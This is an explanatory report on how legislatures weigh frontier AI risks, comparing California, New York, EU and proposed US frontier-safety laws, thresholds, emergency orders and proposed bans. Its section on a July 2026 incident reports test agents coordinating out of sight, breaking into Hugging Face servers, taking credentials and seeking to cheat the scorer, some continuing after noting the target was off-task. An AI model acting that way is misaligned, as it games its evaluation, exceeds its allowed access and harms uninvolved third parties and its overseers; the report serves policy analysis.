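# The role of legislators in weighing the risks and benefits of advanced AI

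## What legislatures do, and who else governs advanced AI

A legislature, called a parliament in many countries, is an elected body that makes law, approves public spending and holds the executive (the government of the day, with its departments and agencies) to account. Legislatures share responsibility for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with executives, companies, courts, researchers, campaign groups and international organisations, and people disagree about how large the legislators' share should be. Over 60 parliaments acted on AI in some form in the two years to early 2026, according to *AI is a question of power*, an opinion piece by Martin Chungong, Secretary General of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments. The count includes public hearings as well as legislation, so it measures interest more than binding law.

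Most of the disagreement concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising medical research. Frontier AI is hard to define in law because developers keep training stronger models, so statutes use measurable criteria, which are the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or both. Companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers, and they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

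Developers also run these models as agents, programs that plan, use tools and pursue an objective over many steps with little human supervision. The Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that public debate still treats AI as a clever search engine or chatbot, and that this makes sensible regulation harder.

### The risks and the claimed benefits

An extreme risk, in this debate, is a risk of mass death, very large damage or loss of human control over AI. The IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, the programme of a webinar for parliamentarians, lists four:

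- offensive cyber capabilities, including risks to nuclear command and control;
- help for non-experts in developing biological and chemical weapons;
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democratic processes;
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

The evidence behind the list is uneven. The Mail & Guardian cites a June 2026 Anthropic analysis that documented actual misuse for cyberattacks, with malicious actors using Claude in increasingly complex stages of their operations. The same article calls the apocalyptic claims unproven.

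Supporters of AI expect better medicine, faster science and higher incomes, and the bodies that press hardest for regulation mostly agree. Chungong mentions breakthroughs in healthcare, new tools for climate science and productivity gains (which would raise incomes), along with precision agriculture and multilingual public services in India, but does not estimate how large these benefits would be. In a statement, the IPU also cites healthcare and education, and warns that countries will not share the benefits fairly unless they act together.

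### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot". Two accounts of it appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI was testing several models for hacking skill, under reduced safeguards, on tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July agents stuck on their tasks, many of which were impossible, found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and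 about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Without human direction, they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They seem to have been trying to cheat on the test. METR concluded that they were mainly after clues to how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. Some agents carried on after noting in their written reasoning that the target was outside their task. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July. One OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how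 much this mattered.

### Five powers

*Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 guidance note from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), describes parliaments' mandate as legislating, holding governments accountable and bringing citizens' values into the rules. Parliaments also have powers over money and treaties.

Legislatures can turn opinions about AI into legal obligations by passing laws. The European Parliament and the member governments jointly adopted the European Union's AI Act in 2024. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, said in 2023 that such laws might include licences for companies that build frontier systems, standards of safety and transparency, and independent audits that test models for dangerous capabilities. It also pointed out that some of these powers are useful only in countries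 with an advanced AI industry. Legislators elsewhere can still revise the law on privacy, discrimination and liability.

Legislatures approve spending, and a law that requires audits achieves little if the budget doesn't pay for auditors. WFD wants legislators to check that regulators and audit bodies have enough money to monitor AI, and that the budget covers safety research. UNDP's *Harnessing AI for Human Development requires future-proofed parliaments* (2025) considers the public money that goes into AI itself, and suggests that parliaments steer tax incentives and government purchasing towards systems that assist workers instead of replacing them.

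Scrutiny, which Americans call "oversight", is a legislature's examination of what governments and companies do. In September 2026, for example, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* announced the findings of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses of the British Parliament. The committee found that British regulators cannot test an AI system before its release, or stop the release if the risk looks unacceptable. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it has no statutory power, and developers deal with it voluntarily. The committee's findings are not binding, but they put the gap on the public record, and ministers then have to defend or close it.

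Representation is harder to define, because much of it consists of passing on complaints. At an IPU session in April 2026, Michelle Rempel Garner, a member of Canada's House of Commons, said that AI was taking over entry-level jobs and deepening youth unemployment, and that industry leaders still controlled most of the debate about regulation (Aydın, 2026, *PAB 152. Genel Kurulu'nda "Yapay Zeka Konusunda Parlamenter Yetkinin Uygulanması" oturumu yapıldı*). UNDP cites a finding that 70% of people feel they have no influence over their government's decisions on AI.

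The fifth power is consent to treaties. Executives negotiate them, and in many countries the legislature must approve them before the state is bound. Legislatures have had almost no chance to use this power on frontier AI, because governments have concluded no treaty that limits it. Meanwhile, legislators can ask for one. The European Parliament did so in a resolution that passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *Parlamentul European cere reguli mai stricte pentru utilizarea inteligenței artificiale*. Most of the resolution concerns the use of AI in European institutions and elections, but it also calls for an international agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

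### Where the executive sits

The strength of these powers depends on the constitution. In Britain, Canada and Australia, ministers sit in parliament and hold office only as long as the lower house supports them. A government with a secure majority can therefore pass an AI bill quickly, and bills it opposes seldom get time for a vote. If Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill, ministers largely decide whether Parliament debates one. The House of Commons could in principle bring the government down over the matter, but that would be an extreme response to a dispute about model testing, and members of the majority could damage their own careers by doing so.

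In the United States, voters elect the president and Congress separately, and neither can dismiss the other over a policy disagreement. Members of Congress write their own bills, and their committees can compel witnesses and documents even when the president objects. This separation can cause deadlock, because the president can veto a bill and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Presidents also act without a vote in Congress. For example, a June 2026 executive order paired AI innovation with security and rejected "overly burdensome regulation", as the Mail & Guardian notes, and in September President Trump announced voluntary pledges by technology companies.

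Congress also has more power than the House of Commons over spending and treaties. It can fund a testing body that the president never asked for, provided the spending bill survives any veto. The Commons can cut or refuse what ministers request but cannot add to it. A treaty in the American sense needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, while the Commons can only delay ratification, though it can do so repeatedly. The European Union fits neither pattern. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes nearly all laws, and the Parliament and the Council of member governments then amend and adopt them.

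### The other actors

After the Hugging Face attack, the public depended on OpenAI for most of what it learned, and even METR's outside inquiry depended on the company's cooperation. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to spend six days at its offices. It set the range of dates they could examine and could strike any non-public information from the report. METR took no fee, though it did accept free use of OpenAI's models. It found the company forthcoming and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report flags. It also admits that fear of discouraging companies from allowing future inquiries affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, a pressure that every outside researcher in this field faces. METR has since called for independent investigations, which could take weeks or months,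 into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The concentration of hardware widens the gap in knowledge. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said on 19 November 2026 that five companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*. International bodies offer principles, declarations and a scientific panel, which The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* calls "vocabulary without obligation".

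| Actor | What it knows | What it can compel | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive and regulators | Intelligence reports; whatever companies must file by law | What statute allows, such as fines and disclosure; in Britain, no tests before release | Voters or parliament remove the government; the government usually appoints the heads of regulators |
| AI security institutes | Results of their own tests on models that developers share | In Britain, nothing: developers take part voluntarily | The executive can close or redirect them; the legislature can cut their funds |
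| Developers | The most: training, internal tests, unreleased models, incidents | Their own staff, and users through terms of service | Boards and shareholders; no voter |
| Civil society | How AI affects particular groups of people | Nothing directly; it can campaign and sue | Members and donors |
| Researchers | Methods of testing, and as much about the models as developers show them | Nothing | Employers and funders; a developer can end their access |
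| Courts | The evidence that the parties bring | Documents, testimony, damages, orders to stop | Almost nobody, by design; legislatures in some countries can remove judges for misconduct |
| International bodies | What member states and expert panels report | Very little without the consent of states | Member governments |

Developers know the most about the systems and answer to no electorate. A legislature knows less than nearly every other group in the table, but within its own territory it can change what most of them have the power to require. For instance, it could give the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models, or give researchers a right of access after an incident.

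### Multi-stakeholder governance

Multi-stakeholder governance is rule-making in which companies, civil society and researchers take part alongside public authorities. The term became established in internet governance, since engineers and companies were running the internet long before most governments took an interest. The United Nations held a World Summit on the Information Society in two phases, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Between the two, a Working Group on Internet Governance had to define internet governance and work out which roles belonged to governments, international organisations, companies and civil society.

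The *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (World Summit on the Information Society, 2005) adopted the group's definition of internet governance, which ITU (2013), the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes in its account of the multi-stakeholder model. Under this definition, governments, the private sector and civil society govern the internet by developing and applying, "in their respective roles", the shared principles, rules and procedures that shape it. The definition does not list parliaments separately. The next paragraph of the Agenda reserves authority over public policy to states, but at a summit the executive acts for the state.

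Under this model, it is unclear whether a legislator working on AI is one stakeholder among many, alongside companies and researchers, or the authority that decides after hearing them. Legislators use both descriptions. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, calls them "critical stakeholders". Aydın reports that Margareta Cederfelt, a member of the Swedish parliament, told the IPU session in April 2026 that bringing AI into legislation was the responsibility of members of parliament and of no other institution. She added that they need not be technology experts to do it. UNDP's *Parliaments at the heart of governing responsible AI* states that technical experts and private actors cannot shape AI governance "alone", which is consistent with either description.

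The argument for giving legislatures authority is that elected representatives should decide which risks a society accepts. An expert can estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, but the IPU treats the decision to accept that chance as a judgement about what a society is willing to accept. Türk made the same point by asking, "who decides what chances we take?" However, legislators know little about frontier models, and their laws bind mainly at home.

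Much of the puzzle dissolves once the setting is clear. Inside its own country a legislature is the authority as a matter of law, and a company that helps to write the rules does so because legislators or ministers let it. At an international summit a visiting member of parliament has no vote and really is one voice among many, until a treaty comes home for approval. What remains is a dispute about how legislators should use the authority they have, and there are four main views:

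- Legislators should place binding safety duties on frontier developers, such as testing their models and reporting incidents, and back those duties with penalties.
- They should forbid certain uses and capabilities outright, or halt the most dangerous development until it is safe.
- They should hold back and rely on existing law where they can, because badly designed rules protect the leading companies, slow useful applications and drive research abroad.
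- They should set the goals in statute and leave the technical detail to regulators, standards bodies or licensed private inspectors, who can revise it faster than a legislature can.

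## The case for binding safety duties on developers

Supporters of binding duties first argue that voluntary promises are weak. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is understandable, since a careful firm that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, but it means the pledge failed under competition, the pressure it most needed to withstand.

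Scott Wiener, who as a California state senator wrote two of the bills discussed below, said in 2024 that industry's voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public. Brando Benifei, the Italian member who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, similarly welcomed it as the world's first binding law on AI.

A second argument is that AI can harm people who never agreed to the risk. A customer who dislikes a developer's safety record can go elsewhere or negotiate better terms. Hugging Face had no such choice before the July attack, because it was not a party to OpenAI's test. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the episode "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Courts can award damages, but no company could pay the damages for mass deaths, so the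 threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes.

Without a binding duty, a firm that spends two months testing a model loses customers to a rival that releases at once. A law that requires both to test removes this disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers. Some developers seem to accept this reasoning. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want a federal law, because one federal rulebook is cheaper to follow than several state ones.

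Members of both parties in Washington are making this case. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, describes the threats from AI as "here and growing by the day" in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), puts more weight on predictability. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he promises protection from catastrophic risk and "clear rules of the road" for developers. In September, Trahan, Obernolte and eight colleagues urged House leaders to act "before true catastrophes occur", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*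 (2026).

### From SB 1047 to the current laws

California first tried a stricter approach. Wiener's SB 1047, from 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it selected models by cost and size and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

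Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. It requires plans and reports but contains no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments, follows California's law closely. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related" frontier-safety statutes. A similar bill in Utah, HB 286, cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

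The European Union regulates general-purpose models as one part of its AI Act. The Act's threshold for the heavier duties is a tenth of California's, and its fines rise with the size of the company. The delay that the EU agreed to in July 2026 concerns a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses.

### A frontier statute, step by step

The most detailed American attempt is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, which Congress has not passed. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) begins by defining which developers it covers. A "frontier developer" is any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI development spending over the preceding three years, including those of affiliated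 companies. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion, while a "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

The bill then defines the harm. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. California's law uses the same two figures, as the copy at Counsel Stack shows. Under the federal bill the incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

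- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Job losses and discrimination fall outside this definition, however widespread they become.

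Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. A large developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it. It must register with the Commerce Department, pay an outside auditor every year to check that it followed the plan, and normally send the department a quarterly summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Internal use matters because a model can do damage before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

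A very large developer must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The auditor checks whether the company followed its plan, while the verifier judges at least every six months whether the plan and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Developers of every size must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts, as does loss of control of a model even if nobody is harmed. California counts loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury.

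The July attack shows the difference. OpenAI disclosed its part within a day of making the connection, so a 72-hour deadline running from that discovery would have changed little. But if agents reaching the internet counts as loss of control, the sightings in late May would have required a report weeks before the attack. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either way. Under California's definition there would have been little to argue about, since nobody was hurt. The attack might still have qualified there as deception by a model, but only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

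For most violations, the US Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. State attorneys general who opt in can also sue.

### The emergency order

Unlike the California and New York laws, the bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending.

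The procedure has two stages. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger leaves no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

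Breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison. An order also covers later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, which stops a company from copying the dangerous abilities into a new system.

The bill limits these severe powers. Apart from constitutional challenges, courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, but after that a developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. Legislators would set the test, and one member of the cabinet would make the decision. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days and a report every six months, but it would have no vote.

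### How the laws compare

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | US FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Not passed; under revision |
| Computing threshold | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, the law presumes "systemic risk"; the Commission can add models below it | Above 10^26 |
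| Money threshold for heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | None | Over three years: revenue above $50 million and $1 billion of AI spending; top tier $5 billion and $10 billion |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety plan; report on new models | Much the same as California | Document models; for systemic risk, also test them, reduce the risks and secure them | Publish and follow a safety plan; report on new models and on internal use |
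| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Compulsory outside check | None | None | The Commission can evaluate a model itself | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the top tier |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission | US and participating state attorneys general |
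| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million under an emergency order |
| Power to halt a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | Emergency order |

The fines differ more than the duties do. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue, which is hardly a deterrent by itself. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act would allow a fine of up to $600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine for a single violation that continued for a year could reach $365 million.

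### From draft to revision

Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. They wrote in an article that AI policy "can only be built to last if it’s written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier AI. It defined large developers as companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, among them the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption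 of state laws*, 2026).

Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the sponsors split the draft because, as a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced on 23 July with six sponsors from both parties. The new bill replaced the $500 million test with the combined tests of revenue and spending. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred the same day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, in part, to the Science Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

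The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also wants broader incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him, so the bill may lose the bipartisan authorship that was supposed to make it last.

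At the start of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act was therefore still a proposal. It expires with the current Congress in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. If President Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory frontier rules but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

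### Which developers fall below the thresholds

California, New York and the June draft all combine a threshold of 10^26 training operations with one of $500 million in revenue. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text it learns from).

The large firm earns $20 billion a year. Its flagship model has 1 trillion parameters and is trained on 50 trillion tokens, so training takes 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^26 operations. The firm exceeds both thresholds, so it has to meet every duty in California's law.

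The smaller firm earns $300 million a year. It has better training methods, so its model needs only 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens to match the flagship on every test, including those of dangerous abilities. Training takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is about a third of California's threshold, so the firm is not a frontier developer and owes the state no safety plan, model report or incident report. It would still owe nothing if it earned $20 billion but trained nothing larger. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the firm either, but the European law would, because its threshold is 10^25.

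Suppose the smaller firm trains a successor with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. California would require the firm to report on the new model and to report incidents, but not to publish a safety plan, because its revenue is below $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the firm would have to publish a plan and pay for an annual audit if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Counting spending has the advantage of covering companies that have raised a lot of money but sell little. But the bill also requires more than $50 million in revenue, so a laboratory with no product would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

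### Do computing thresholds age?

Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 gets stronger with time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.5 × 10^25 after one year and 1.25 × 10^25 after two. A law with a fixed threshold would then no longer cover some models as capable as those it was written to cover. The European threshold would cover them for only a little over two years longer.

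Defenders of thresholds reply that the law is meant to cover the most advanced models as they change. The leading companies keep increasing the size of their training runs, new dangers are likely to appear in their models first, and developers can estimate computing power before training starts. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance that it applies only to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves startups alone. This is a decent answer for risks that come from a model being more advanced than all others, but a poor one for weapons. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is no safer two years later because stronger models exist, and by then more firms can afford to train one.

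It matters a good deal who can change the threshold and in which direction. The European Commission can amend its threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users. California's technology department recommends updates each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review the thresholds every two years and consider gains in efficiency, but the Under Secretary can only raise them. Raising them makes sense if computing becomes so cheap that harmless companies exceed them. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, however, the thresholds have to come down, and Congress would have to pass another law to lower them.

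### Disclosure or safety?

Critics also object that these laws make companies describe their precautions without ensuring that the precautions are good. This is largely true of SB 53. A developer chooses its own risk thresholds and writes its own plan, and it can be fined for breaking the plan but not for writing a weak one. It can also change the plan if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it.

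The FRONTIER Act goes further, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the plans and the verifier would judge whether they were adequate. When a verifier recommends a correction, the company must describe what it has done or intends to do about it. However, the bill sets a fine only for failing to respond, not for responding and leaving the problem in place. Regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which the Under Secretary must write, might close some of this gap. Otherwise the next step is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophe.

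*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post that is otherwise fairly favourable to the bill, concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill and asked for tools to make companies fix known weaknesses earlier.

The best reply is that disclosure rules with penalties also constrain developers somewhat. A company that publishes a plan can no longer quietly ignore it, and one that knowingly misreports its test results risks a fine. Incident reports would also give legislators evidence that they now get mainly from the companies' own announcements. Legislators also have a technical reason to require less, since there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe, and a law that set one today might set the wrong one. More modest requirements may also be easier to enact.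 SB 1047, which would have forbidden unsafe releases, failed, while SB 53 required less and became law. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates.

All of this justifies starting with disclosure but not stopping there, and some laws and bills already go further. The EU requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce the risks they find. In the United States, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to test for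 serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

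## The case for bans, pauses and fixed limits

A developer could publish a safety plan, pass its audit, report every incident within 72 hours and still build a system that nobody can control. Supporters of bans start from that possibility. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some possible outcomes of advanced AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control, are irreversible.
2. Nobody can yet show that certain systems would not cause them.
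3. Reporting and audit duties work too late to prevent them.
4. The legislature should therefore forbid the building of those systems until somebody shows that they are safe.

The main target is superintelligence, a still theoretical form of AI that would far exceed human ability across most tasks.

Critics of the first premise accept that extinction is irreversible but question whether AI could cause it. The evidence that it could is mostly the opinion of people who work on AI. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for aligning Anthropic's models with their users' interests, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Nobody knows how to measure such a probability, and people who were already worried may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Supporters of a ban reply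 that the probability doesn't have to be high, because even a small chance of extinction is a reason for caution. This leaves open how small a chance would justify a ban.

Like the second premise, the law requires evidence in advance when a failure could harm many people. A company cannot sell a new medicine until trials show that it is safe enough, and a trial that goes wrong harms a limited number of patients. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of these trials, and in July OpenAI could not keep its test agents inside the test. The objection that no technology could meet the premise's standard still has some force. Engineers learned to make aircraft safe by flying them, and AI researchers learn about control partly by studying powerful models. A ban on the largest systems also bans experiments on them. Researchers could work on smaller models, but the results might not carry over.

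Critics of the third premise can point to the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, which could stop a model before it did any harm. However, the Secretary of Commerce could act only on a danger that somebody had noticed. In July, 12 days passed between the agents' first messages to one another and OpenAI's discovery of its part in the attack. Hugging Face could recover from that delay, but a country facing an engineered pandemic might not. As defenders of reporting say, small incidents may give warning of large ones, but only if they happen first.

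Even if all three premises are true, they support a prohibition that ends when the evidence arrives, not a permanent ban. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for this kind of conditional prohibition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) quotes the statement's condition for lifting it, a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The practical difference may be small, because any later legislature could repeal a permanent ban, but if the law stated a test, developers would at least know what they had to prove.

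### Four devices

People use the word "ban" for several different things:

| Device | Example | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Sanders–Casar bill, on superintelligence | Building or deploying such a system | Repeal |
| Pause with a condition | Sanders–Casar bill, on advanced AI; Khanna's planned bill, on self-improving models | Development of those systems | New federal safety rules |
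| Required ability to shut down | Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing, until something goes badly wrong | Repeal |
| Limit on a single use | The EU's ban on social scoring | One use of AI, whatever the model | Repeal |

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The EU uses the same threshold, which is lower than California's, so the pause would cover some models that California's law does not.

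The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

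The condition for ending the pause gives the president a lot of power, because the president would nominate the head of the department. A president who opposed the pause could rush out minimal rules, while one who supported it could leave posts empty. Sanders chose a different condition in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. It would last until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates" it, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress would keep the decision, but deadlock there would prolong the moratorium indefinitely.

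Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, wants a narrower pause. His planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring. It would also make it a crime to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations, and would penalise employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. The pause on self-improvement could prevent such destruction. The criminal penalties might deter an engineer, but by the ban supporters' own argument, punishing someone after a population has been destroyed is too late.

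A required off switch is much milder, and it has support in both American parties. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep a technical means of shutting down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a separate bill that would leave the switch in the companies' hands. In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would create a last-resort power to halt a runaway system, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The British government has rejected the idea of a kill switch.

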